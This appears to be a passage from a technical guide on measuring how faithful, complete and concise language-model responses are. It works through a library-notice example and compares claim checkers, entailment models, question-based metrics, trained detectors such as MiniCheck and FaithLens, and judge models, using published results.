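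Extraction can also hide errors. A language model that lists the claims in a response may correct a mistake, and the checker then approves a claim the response never made. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) therefore have the extracting model copy each claim word for word. But some copied claims, such as "The library will be closed then", are unclear on their own. Either the extractor has to rewrite the claim so that it stands alone, which researchers call decontextualisation, or the checker needs the conversation as well as the source.

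Oukelmoun and colleagues' HallDetect scores each claim as the highest probability that any part of the source supports it, minus the highest probability that any part contradicts it. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the response. Otherwise, it takes the geometric mean of the n claim scores (the nth root of their product) and flags the response if the mean is below 0.5.

Suppose the claims in Reply C score 0.93, 0.96 and 0.02. The last score is close to zero because the notice neither supports nor contradicts daily emptying. An ordinary average would be 0.64, but the geometric mean is 0.26, so HallDetect flags the reply. The same addition could go unflagged in a longer reply. With nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.65. The rule is therefore strict about contradictions in responses of any length, but strict about additions mainly in short ones. An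 addition in a long reply can still trigger the flag by chance, because its score is the difference between two small numbers and can land just below zero. Evaluators should keep the list of unsupported claims rather than rely on the combined score alone.

Checking every claim separately soon requires a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) cites a set of model-written biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 claims. Comparing every claim with five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography.

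### Word overlap with the source

The cheapest checkers skip the claims and count words. Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge-F1, which combines the share of the response's words that occur in the source (precision, P) with the share of the source's words that occur in the response (recall, R):

P = shared words ÷ words in the response

R = shared words ÷ words in the source

Knowledge-F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

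Here are three responses, scored against k₃ alone, "Loans due in between are extended to 30 April":

| Response | P | R | Knowledge-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loans due in between are extended to 30 April." | 9/9 | 9/9 | 1.00 |
| "Loans due in between are extended to 30 May." | 8/9 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| "Your loan is extended to 30 April." | 4/7 | 4/9 | 0.50 |

The wrong date lowers the score by 0.11, while putting the right date in words the user can understand lowers it by 0.50. The same thing happens on real data. In Shuster and colleagues' tests on Wizard of Wikipedia, copying out the passage scored 100 by definition, people's own replies scored 35.9, and the language model BART scored 61.2 when it had the right passage. BART still scored 17.7 without any passage, presumably because any two texts on a topic share some words.

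Much of the trouble with Knowledge-F1 comes from recall, since a good reply has no reason to repeat the whole source. Scored against all 38 words of the notice, "Your loan is extended to 30 April" gets a Knowledge-F1 of only 0.22. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, kept only precision, which raised the rank correlation with human verdicts from −0.10 to 0.50. They acknowledge that a model can still score well by copying the source. Precision also doesn't measure whether facts are used in the right place. "Your loan is extended to 14 April" has the wrong date but gets the same precision as the correct reply, 5/7, because "14" appears in another sentence of the notice.

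Knowledge-BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural network such as BERT turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The precision form finds the most similar source token for each response token and averages the results:

precision = (1 ÷ number of response tokens) × Σ (highest cosine similarity to any source token)

"Loan" can now match "loans", and "shut" can match "closed", so paraphrases lose less. But wrong dates also lose less, because "May" and "April" occur in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. If their similarity were 0.9 and the other eight words matched perfectly, the altered copy of k₃ would score 0.99. Yang and colleagues still used the precision form in 2025, though they paired it with the FaithDial critic and a judge model.

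Overlap measures are still a quick way to spot replies that copy the source wholesale, but they are poor at finding false claims, because a false claim about the source usually takes most of its words from the source.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To check faithfulness, the source serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. With the library notice as the premise, the model should label "The returns box is at the side door" as entailed, "The library reopens on 1 April" as contradicted, and "Someone empties the box daily" as neutral. Many checkers merge contradicted and neutral into "unsupported".

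These models are small. The one in HallDetect has 435 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. Their main weakness is handling long sources, since many accept only about 512 tokens. A common remedy, which the checker SummaC popularised in 2022, is to compare each sentence of the response with each sentence or chunk of the source. The checker keeps the highest support score for each response sentence and averages these scores.

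Splitting the source can separate a fact from what it depends on. Sentence k₃ extends loans "due in between", but the dates are in k₁ and k₂, so a model that receives only k₃ can't tell whether a book due on 20 March qualifies. HallDetect reduces this risk by cutting the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and comparing every claim with all 31, so that at least one piece should contain all the sentences needed to check the claim.

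Oukelmoun and colleagues report that HallDetect beat methods that need similarly little compute on three of four benchmarks. They did not test it against MiniCheck, which they call the most directly comparable system, so it is unclear how HallDetect ranks among current detectors.

#### Results by task

Faujdar and Kadvani tested four lightweight methods on an ordinary laptop, using HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote plausible but false answers, dialogue replies and summaries. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Semantic similarity compares a single vector for the whole source with a single vector for the response. The ensemble takes a weighted average of the scores from semantic similarity and the entailment model. Each result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher hallucination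 score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation | Responses per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 | about 900 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 | 58 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 | 62 |
| Entailment model | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 | 3.9 |
| Ensemble | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 | 3.7 |

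Accuracy drops steeply from left to right, and on summaries no method does much better than guessing. A method's accuracy on short answers therefore does not predict its accuracy on summaries. F1 can hide this poor performance. BERTScore had the highest F1 on summaries, 0.658, but only because it labelled nearly all of them hallucinated.

Faujdar and Kadvani counted higher overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination, because HaluEval's false answers tend to share more with the source than its true ones do. If they had counted lower overlap as the sign, as is usual, ROUGE-L would have scored 0.183 on question answering, far worse than guessing. Length is a likely reason for the false answers' higher overlap, since some of the correct answers are just a name or a number, such as "two", whereas a false one may be a full sentence like "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama".

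The ensemble benefits from the same quirk because it gives similarity 60 per cent of the weight on question answering. Faujdar and Kadvani recommend it as the default for questions and dialogue, but I expect it would lose much of its lead on an assistant whose faithful answers are also full sentences. The entailment model's scores are a safer guide. That model also had trouble with bare answers, often flagging correct ones because they contained so little for it to confirm. Joining the question and answer into one statement before checking would probably help.

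Automatic checking did badly on summarisation partly because the entailment model received only the first 800 characters of the source, while the median document had 3,458. Faujdar and Kadvani varied how much of the source the model received, then tried splitting the text.

| Source text given to the entailment model | AUC on summaries |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 | 0.567 |
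| First 1,600 | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 | 0.577 |
| 800-character chunks, lowest-scoring summary sentence counts | 0.633 |
| 800-character chunks, average over summary sentences | 0.683 |

Giving the checker more text helped until the input exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens. Splitting the text into chunks helped most, but it needed about 20 times as many comparisons, so a batch of 2,000 summaries that had taken nine minutes would take about three hours. Even with chunking, the checker rated the faithful summary in a pair as more suspicious almost a third of the time.

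### Question answering

A reader who suspects a date in a summary might look up that date in the original. Q², the metric that Honovich, Choshen and colleagues built for dialogue in *Q²*, automates this kind of lookup. Take the false reply "The library reopens on 1 April":

1. Q² marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, here "The library" and "1 April".
2. A question-writing model produces questions to which each phrase is the answer, such as "When does the library reopen?" A second model then answers each question from the reply. If it doesn't return the original phrase, Q² discards the question.
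3. The answering model looks for an answer to the same question in the source. It finds "14 April", or reports that there is no answer.
4. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0. For the rest, an entailment model compares "When does the library reopen? 14 April" with "When does the library reopen? 1 April". Entailment scores 1 and contradiction 0, while a neutral result scores the word overlap between the answers.
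5. The reply's score is the average over its questions.

The entailment step lets "LA" match "Los Angeles", which simple word matching would reject. Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on 1,088 replies from two dialogue systems, which three of the researchers had labelled by hand. They counted replies scoring 0.5 or below as inconsistent. Accuracy was 77.3 per cent for Q², 73.1 per cent for Q² without the entailment step, and 65.3 per cent for an entailment model applied directly to the whole reply.

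Most of Q²'s mistakes were false alarms. It caught 86.7 per cent of the inconsistent replies but also flagged about a third of the consistent ones. When the answering model fails to find a fact that is in the source, Q² scores the question zero, the same score it gives when the fact is invented. For one of the two systems, the answering model found no answer to 15 per cent of the questions about consistent replies.

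Q² can also miss errors outside noun phrases. One of the dataset's false replies describes coffee as "very acidic", but the word in the source is "slightly". The question for the phrase "coffee" is "What is very acidic?", and if the answering model still returns "Coffee", Q² misses the error.

Another problem is specific to assistants. Q² screens out opinions by dropping questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your". This makes sense for chat about hobbies, but the library user needs someone to check "Your loan is extended to 30 April", and Q² would drop a question about "your loan" before checking it against the source. If no question survives, Q² applies the entailment model to the whole reply instead.

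Question-based checkers don't combine well with claim splitting either. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) found a similar metric, QAFactEval, less reliable on single-sentence claims because they contain too few phrases to ask about. QAFactEval is also slower because it runs several models for each response. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, running it on 13,000 test items cost $1.87, compared with $0.24 for a small trained detector.

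### Small trained detectors

Developers can also train a model to decide whether a document supports a claim. The FaithDial critic was an early example that worked well on one dataset but generalised poorly to others. Training data is the main obstacle, because human labels are expensive and the older entailment datasets rarely require a model to combine information from several sentences.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the training examples for MiniCheck. They split human-written claims into single facts. For every fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that prove it only together, then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim. For the loan extension, one sentence might give the closure dates and the other might say that loans due during the closure run to 30 April. If either were missing, the document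 would not show that a book due on 20 March is extended.

A second method started from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarised part of a document in one sentence. The researchers then deleted the document's sentences one at a time and used GPT-4 to check whether the summary still followed from what remained. Both methods apply the idea behind a removal test to training. The detector has to learn what evidence a claim needs, because claims on the same topic appear with both labels.

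The two methods yielded 14,000 examples, to which the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The best version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7 per cent on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten human-labelled datasets, and GPT-4 scored 75.3. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. But on answers to questions written by experts, both scored about 59, which isn't much better than guessing.

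MiniCheck only returns a score, so a user who disagrees with it has nothing to examine. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an eight-billion-parameter detector that also writes an explanation. They began with public training examples, for which DeepSeek-V3.2, a large reasoning model, wrote a chain of reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. They kept an example only if it passed three filters:

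- The verdict matched the existing label.
- The explanation made the model they were about to train, Llama-3.1-8B, more confident in the correct label.
- The example, placed in the prompt, helped Llama with at least half of a varied set of other cases. This was meant to preserve variety, since the first filter tends to favour easy examples.

They fine-tuned Llama on what remained, then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers for each case, and each earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if an untrained copy of Llama reached the correct verdict after reading the explanation. The last reward is clever but limited, because an explanation can earn it by stating the right verdict clearly, even if its reasons are poor.

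Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 tasks, including summaries, answers from retrieved documents and claims that require several steps of reasoning. They used a cleaned version of the benchmarks, because earlier researchers had found that 9.1 per cent of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6 per cent mislabelled. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated claims. The costs are for 1,200 examples.

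| Detector | Average over 12 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 56.3 | – |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 80.7 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |

FaithLens had a higher average score than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the twelve tasks, FaithLens on four, and they tied on one. FaithLens's higher average comes from large margins on two summarisation tasks. Si and colleagues say that FaithLens outperforms GPT-5.2, but a fairer summary is that the two were about equally accurate in December 2025, when FaithLens cost roughly 150 times less. Without the filters, FaithLens's average fell to 81.2, so they account for a good part of the result.

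Neither team found much reason to split sentences into smaller claims. In MiniCheck's tests, splitting changed GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's own by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. FaithLens gained 0.2 points. Splitting whole summaries had larger but mixed effects. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran detectors on entire summaries and then on their separate claims. Checking separate claims raised the balanced accuracy of a 355-million-parameter MiniCheck from 62.5 to 68.8 per cent, but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 73.5 to 71.2. Checking sentence by sentence is therefore a sensible default. An evaluator who needs to know which part of a flagged sentence is wrong can split that sentence afterwards.

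### Judge models

A judge model needs instructions but no training. The instructions must cover the same points as guidelines for human annotators, including which unit to label and how to treat inference, common knowledge and greetings. They should also specify whether the user's statements count as part of the source, and forbid the judge to fill gaps in the source from its own knowledge. Having the judge quote the supporting passage before it gives a verdict lets a person check a disputed case in seconds.

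The wording of the prompt can matter a good deal. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector on RAGTruth, a collection of human-labelled responses, with a generic question and with one specifically about faithfulness. The specific question raised AUC from 0.788 to 0.880, but on two other benchmarks the choice of question made a difference of 0.03 or less. *KoBLEX* (2025), which covers legal questions that require several provisions, reports a correlation with human scores of 0.85 for a judge given detailed, strict guidelines and 0.07 for an existing faithfulness score. Plain word overlap reached 0.61, so the human graders were probably judging whether the answer was correct as well as whether the provisions supported it, which would put a pure faithfulness score at a disadvantage.

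A prompt that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. Tamber and colleagues ran GPT-4o with two published prompts for judging whole summaries. On summaries from RAGTruth, the first prompt reached 82.6 per cent balanced accuracy and the second 85.1 per cent. On FaithBench, the first prompt did better, with 65.9 per cent against 62.5 per cent.

Evaluators who want more than a yes or no can ask the judge for a rating from 1 to 5, or use the probability it assigns to its verdict. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) compared the two on answers to factual questions. Ratings agreed better with human judgements on short answers, and probabilities agreed slightly better on long ones. The judge compared responses with reference answers instead of a source, so the result may not carry over to checking against a source. The paper also cites several studies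 in which judges labelled texts faithful too often.

#### Showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues tested models on FaithBench's deliberately difficult summaries. With an ordinary prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting did best, with 68.8 per cent balanced accuracy.

Their alternative, FaithJudge, gives the judge other summaries of the same article, along with the spans annotators marked in them, the relevant source text and the annotators' labels. The researchers showed the judge nine of FaithBench's ten summaries of an article and tested it on the tenth. With the same model as judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0 per cent. With GPT-4o, it rose from 65.9 to 79.5 per cent. Combining several judges by majority vote did no better than o3-mini alone.

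The examples probably help because different models tend to misinterpret the same passages. If three earlier summaries misstated who was suing whom, the judge can check that point closely in the next one. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations but also raised slightly more false alarms.

FaithJudge still missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. The 84 per cent excludes summaries that annotators had called benign or questionable. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign ones, so it doesn't treat harmless additions consistently. The gains were smaller on material not selected to fool detectors. On RAGTruth, balanced accuracy rose from 81.6 to 85.4 per cent for question answering, and from 75.1 to 85.1 per cent for descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

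The method only works where people have already labelled several responses to the same source, so it can't be used on live conversations, where every source and request may be new. It suits a fixed test set that a team reuses whenever it considers a new model, since the labelling then only has to be done once.

### Judging a whole conversation

A checker that looks at one reply at a time can miss an error whose cause is several turns back, or flag an error that isn't there. In one case from *Just Ask Jev*, an assistant accepted a made-up report as part of the source, then withdrew it in the final reply, saying "I made a mistake earlier." The human label for that reply was "no hallucination", but the detector put the probability of hallucination at 0.61 to 0.78. The prompt has to specify whether the detector should judge the last reply or everything before it.

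Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, judge complete conversations with voice assistants that rebook flights or handle staff requests. The source is broader here. It includes the assistant's instructions, what the user said, and whatever the assistant's tools returned, such as a booking record. The judge rates five kinds of failure separately:

- using a detail in a tool request that nothing in the conversation supplied
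- misreporting what a tool returned
- breaking a policy in the instructions
- acting on an ambiguous request without asking
- stating anything else that has no source

The definitions don't overlap, so the judge should count each problem once. A rating of 3 means no problem, 2 means a minor or ambiguous one, and 1 means a clear violation with real consequences, such as quoting the wrong fee. The conversation gets the lowest of its five ratings and passes with a 2 or a 3. An average could hide an invented fee if the other four categories had no problems. But taking the lowest rating makes it harder for long conversations to pass, and an assistant that gives up early has fewer chances to fail. The pass rate also depends on counting a 2 as a pass. Across 12 systems, 56.4 per cent of conversations passed, but only 24.4 per cent had no problems.

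To write the judge's prompt, Bogavelli and colleagues ran three leading models on a development set and used their disagreements to find ambiguities in the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 judged faithfulness most accurately, getting 83.9 per cent of 137 examples right, compared with 70.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. On 63 new conversations, Claude's weighted kappa with two linguists was 0.836, higher than the 0.740 between the linguists. However, the linguists could see the judges' analyses, because problems in long transcripts were hard to find without help. This probably brought their ratings closer to the judge's, so 0.836 should be treated as an upper estimate.

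### Choosing a checker

The choice depends mainly on how many responses there are, how long the sources are, and what hardware, outside services and human labels are available.

| Situation | Reasonable starting point | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short sources, no graphics card, no outside service | Entailment model, with the user's question joined to the answer | False alarms on very short answers |
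| Long sources, same limits | Entailment model on chunks of the source | Slow, and still weak on summaries |
| High volume, with a graphics card | MiniCheck or FaithLens, sentence by sentence | Evidence scattered over a long source |
| A few hundred responses, difficult sources, outside service allowed | Judge model with detailed instructions | Results that shift with the wording |
| Fixed test set for comparing models | FaithJudge, after labelling several responses per source | Errors unlike any in the examples |
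| Assistant that uses tools over many turns | Judge model on the whole conversation | Long transcripts that people struggle to verify |

The choice of checker usually depends on how much text needs checking. If an assistant writes 100,000 replies a day with five sentences each, checking every sentence at the prices Si and colleagues paid would cost about $6,400 a day with GPT-5.2 and $40 with FaithLens. Longer sources would raise both figures.

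A company that can't afford to have a judge check every reply can run a small detector on all of them and send the flagged ones to the judge. It should also send the judge a random sample of the replies that passed. Otherwise the judge can correct the detector's false alarms, but nobody will find out what the detector missed.

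## Measuring completeness, conciseness and filler

Reply B to the library user, "The library will be closed then", has perfect claim precision, but it doesn't tell the user what to do about the book. A claim checker examines only the claims in a response, so a model can raise its score by making fewer claims.

To measure what a response leaves out, an evaluator needs a list of the key facts it should convey. The user whose book is due on 20 March needs three: the library is closed that day, the loan now runs to 30 April, and there is a returns box at the side door. Reply B conveys one of them, so its completeness is 33 per cent. The evaluator writes the list before reading any responses, marks which sentences of each response convey each key fact, and then counts.

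### From the Pyramid method to FineSurE

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced this kind of scoring in 2004 with the Pyramid method, which they designed to make human judgements of a summary's content less subjective. As *QAPyramid* (2024) explains, experts first break human-written reference summaries into small units of content, and annotators then decide whether a new summary contains each unit. The experts create the units only once per dataset, and annotators can use them to score any number of systems.

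In the original method, a unit's weight is the number of reference summaries that contain it. Suppose three librarians each write a reply to the user. All three mention the loan extension, two mention the returns box and one mentions the closure, so the weights are 3, 2 and 1. If a reply's score is the sum of the weights of the facts it includes, divided by the total of 6, Reply B gets 1/6 and Reply C gets 5/6. Unlike a plain list of the three facts, the weights show how far the librarians agreed about what matters. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) describes the score as essentially a measure of recall, the share of the wanted content that the summary covers.

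Later versions gave up some of this information to save labour. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a 2019 revision that stopped merging and weighting the units, and a 2021 system that had software extract approximate units. FineSurE, the 2024 method that Song and colleagues built around language models, also gives every key fact the same weight. It defines a key fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information and involves at most two or three entities. Its three scores are:

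Faithfulness = sentences without a factual error ÷ all sentences in the response

Completeness = key facts that the response conveys ÷ all key facts on the list

Conciseness = sentences that convey at least one key fact ÷ all sentences in the response

A language model evaluates the response in two passes. In the first, it compares the response with the source and assigns each sentence of the response to one of nine categories: seven specific types of error, "other error" and "no error". In the second, it receives the response and a list of key facts, answers yes or no to whether the response conveys each fact, and gives the line numbers of the sentences that do. Completeness and conciseness are both calculated from the second pass, so one wrong match can affect both.

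### Scoring the library replies

| Reply | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0/1 | 0/3 | 0/1 |
| B | 1/1 | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C without its first two sentences | 0/1 | 2/3 | 1/1 |

The last sentence of Reply C contains the reply's only key facts, the loan extension and the returns box, but also the unsupported claim "emptied daily". Faithfulness is still 2/3 because "Great question!" and "Libraries are wonderful places" count as free of error. Deleting those two sentences would improve the reply but lower its faithfulness to zero. FineSurE has no category for sentences that state no fact, so "Great question!" has to be labelled "no error". A stricter checker could label the remark about wonderful places an addition to the notice, which would lower faithfulness to 1/3. Sentence-level faithfulness scores should exclude sentences without factual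 content.

Conciseness also depends on punctuation. If Reply C's sentences were joined with commas, they would count as a single sentence that conveys key facts, and its conciseness would rise from 33 to 100 per cent with all the filler still there. Counting words avoids this problem. Of the 28 words in Reply C, 18 convey the loan extension and the returns box, so it scores 64 per cent. However, word counts need finer labelling, and neither version penalises repetition. A reply that gives the new due date in three successive sentences scores 100 per cent, so repetition needs a separate check.

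F1, the harmonic mean of claim precision (P) and completeness (R), is a common way to combine the two. Reply B has P = 1 and R = 1/3, and Reply C has 2/3 for both. The ordinary average is 0.67 for both replies, but F1 is 0.50 for Reply B and 0.67 for Reply C, because a harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure. F1 therefore discourages a model from saying almost nothing. But it also ranks Reply C, which contains an invented detail, above Reply B, which is merely short, and a hospital might well prefer the opposite order. F1 also ignores filler, since a pleasantry is neither a claim nor a key fact.

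### Agreement with people

Song and colleagues tested the matching on REALSumm, a collection of 2,500 news summaries by 25 systems. People had already listed key facts for the source articles and marked which ones each summary contained. The figures below are correlations between each method's scores and the scores calculated from the human labels, with GPT-4 as the judge throughout.

| Method | Completeness | Conciseness |
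|---|---|---|
| One overall rating from 1 to 5 | 0.301 | 0.284 |
| The same, with human key facts in the prompt | 0.546 | 0.453 |
| FineSurE with key facts from GPT-4 | 0.571 | 0.438 |
| FineSurE with human key facts | 0.688 | 0.505 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the judge the list of key facts, which raised the correlation for completeness by 0.245. Having the judge match the facts one at a time added another 0.142. In one example, a summary contained eight of the ten key facts identified by humans. FineSurE counted seven, whereas an overall rating gave the summary two out of five.

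Agreement on conciseness is weaker, probably because a news summary has only a few sentences, so a single wrong match can shift the score by a third. Replacing the human key facts with GPT-4's lowered both correlations. GPT-4 and the human annotators had both extracted their facts from a reference summary, so the loss must come largely from how each list split and worded the same material. This automatic version also still needs someone to write a good reference summary first.

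Current models are good at matching key facts to summaries, which is easier than compiling the list of facts. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had six graduate students label 120 summaries and compared seven models' decisions with the students' majority verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.958 over 1,871 matching decisions, and GPT-4o reached 0.935.

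Zhou and colleagues used this approach to score 28 models' summaries of 1,800 conversations. The conversations included chats between friends, medical consultations and meetings, and every model received the same instruction to summarise the conversation. Faithfulness here is the share of a summary's individual claims that the conversation supports.

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
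|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 59.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.1 | 58.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 49.7 | 75.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 93.3 | 42.2 | 72.4 |

GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about the same on faithfulness, but GPT-5 conveyed 32 points more of the key facts than GPT-4o mini, a difference that measuring only faithfulness would miss. Across all 28 models, faithfulness ranged from 91.0 to 96.4 per cent and completeness from 42.2 to 81.7. Models that reason before answering scored clearly higher on completeness and conciseness than similar models that don't, but not on faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 11.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on completeness and half a point lower on faithfulness.

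The size of the gaps in completeness depends partly on the instruction, which did not specify a length or purpose. A model that wrote a short summary lost points even though the instruction allowed it. Evaluators can avoid this by giving every model the same word limit, as *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) did for summaries of medical abstracts. It measured how much of the answers to a set of standard questions each summary contained. GPT-4o's 200-word summaries averaged 0.81 and Llama 3.1's averaged 0.71. Both models wrote about the same number of words, so GPT-4o fit more of the answers into the same length.

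### Who decides what is key

A completeness score is only as good as the list of facts the summary is checked against. Song and colleagues consider people best placed to write this list because they know what matters in their field. A summary of a medical consultation should include every symptom and the treatment the doctor recommended, while a summary of a sales call should put the customer's problem and the next action first.

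Even specialists disagree about what a summary should include. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience* asked 18 specialists to rate how important it was for a summary to answer each of 10 to 21 questions, such as what the main treatment in a trial was. The average correlation between two specialists' ratings was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for abstracts of medical trials, 0.26 for the related-work sections of papers on language technology, and 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. For the last two, one specialist's list would reflect that person's interests more than the text. The specialists rated the questions for a whole type of document, without a particular reader's request to consider.

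A request narrows the choice considerably. The librarians might argue about whether a summary of the notice should mention the children's room, but hardly about whether someone with an overdue book needs to hear of it. If the task is instead to summarise the whole notice, the list grows to five: the closure from 3 March, the reopening on 14 April, the loan extension, the returns box and the children's room. Consider this summary:

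"The library is closed for repairs from 3 March and reopens on 14 April. Loans due in between are extended to 30 April. The returns box is at the side door. The children's room is shut until June."

It scores 100 per cent for both completeness and conciseness against the five facts. As an answer to the user with the book, it is still complete, but its conciseness falls to 67 per cent because the last sentence is then a digression. The ideal reply to that user, which mentions 20 March, the new due date and the returns box, scores badly as a summary of the notice. A lenient annotator would credit it with three of the five facts, and a strict one with only the returns box, since it gives neither the closure dates nor the general rule about loans.

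Adding a minor fact to the list also usually lowers completeness, because most responses leave it out, but it can only raise conciseness, because more sentences now match a listed fact. Splitting facts changes completeness too. If an evaluator divides the loan extension into "the loan is extended" and "the new date is 30 April", Reply B falls from 1/3 to 1/4 and Reply C rises from 2/3 to 3/4. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) reports that agreement between fact lists, whether written by people or models, remained highly variable after several rounds of detailed guidelines, with especially marked disagreement over how finely to split facts. *QAPyramid* likewise finds the usual definition of a content unit ambiguous and replaces the units with question-answer pairs. Comparing completeness scores across benchmarks is therefore unsafe unless their lists split facts about equally finely.

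#### Lists written by a model

Writing lists of key facts by hand is slow, and Zhou and colleagues needed 27,631 facts, so they had Gemini 3 Pro propose facts for each conversation and then review its own proposals. They kept the facts that passed this review. Human experts, all co-authors, checked only the 4,759 that the model had rejected, and restored the 1,659 that they unanimously considered key. The experts' agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.60).

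The experts judged that the model had wrongly rejected a third of these facts. The true share may be higher, because the experts saw the model's reasons for each rejection and may have been swayed by them. About 94 per cent of the final list had no human review, and nobody in this procedure looked for facts that the model had failed to propose. The scores therefore measure how closely the summaries match Gemini 3 Pro's selection of important facts, with some human correction. This does not seem to have favoured other Gemini models, as GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on completeness.

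Models are consistent in what they treat as important, but their priorities differ from those of specialists. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience* had 13 models summarise each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model drops the least important material first. Each model's priorities barely changed between runs, but their average correlation with the specialists' ratings was at most 0.35. Asking the models to rate importance directly gave a higher correlation, 0.53 for GPT-4o. All three physicians rated the statistical results of a trial five out of five for importance, while the summaries implied a rating of about 2.5. For the astrophysics papers, the summaries implied a rating of 4.6 for the broader context, which the specialists rated at 2.4, partly because expert readers can supply it themselves. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures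 may differ for newer ones.

How a model drafts the list also matters. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports a blind comparison in which people preferred the new benchmark's key-fact lists to an earlier benchmark's 75 per cent of the time. A sensible compromise for most teams is to let a model propose a generous list, then have two or three people who know the users mark each fact as essential, optional or irrelevant and add any that are missing. Completeness then counts only the essential facts, and a sentence that conveys an optional fact should not count as filler.

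Annotators also need a rule for facts that a response mentions but plays down. "Some libraries extend loans when they close, but I wouldn't count on it" mentions the loan extension but leaves the user misinformed. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) has a separate verdict, "dismissed", for key points that a response raises only to set aside. On 200 pairs of responses and key points, the judge model agreed with each of two annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other, and most of the disagreements involved this verdict. For faithfulness work, a dismissed key fact should count as missing.

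### When all the relevant facts are known

Most lists of key facts are debatable, but a program can produce the list from some kinds of data. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used Formula 1 timing data. Models received a structured record of a race and had to explain a decision, such as why a driver changed tyres when he did. Fixed rules derived every fact the answer should cover, including the number of stops, the laps on which they happened, the change of tyres and the finishing position. With the full set known, Santillana could measure recall exactly. The results below are for answers in Portuguese.

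| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

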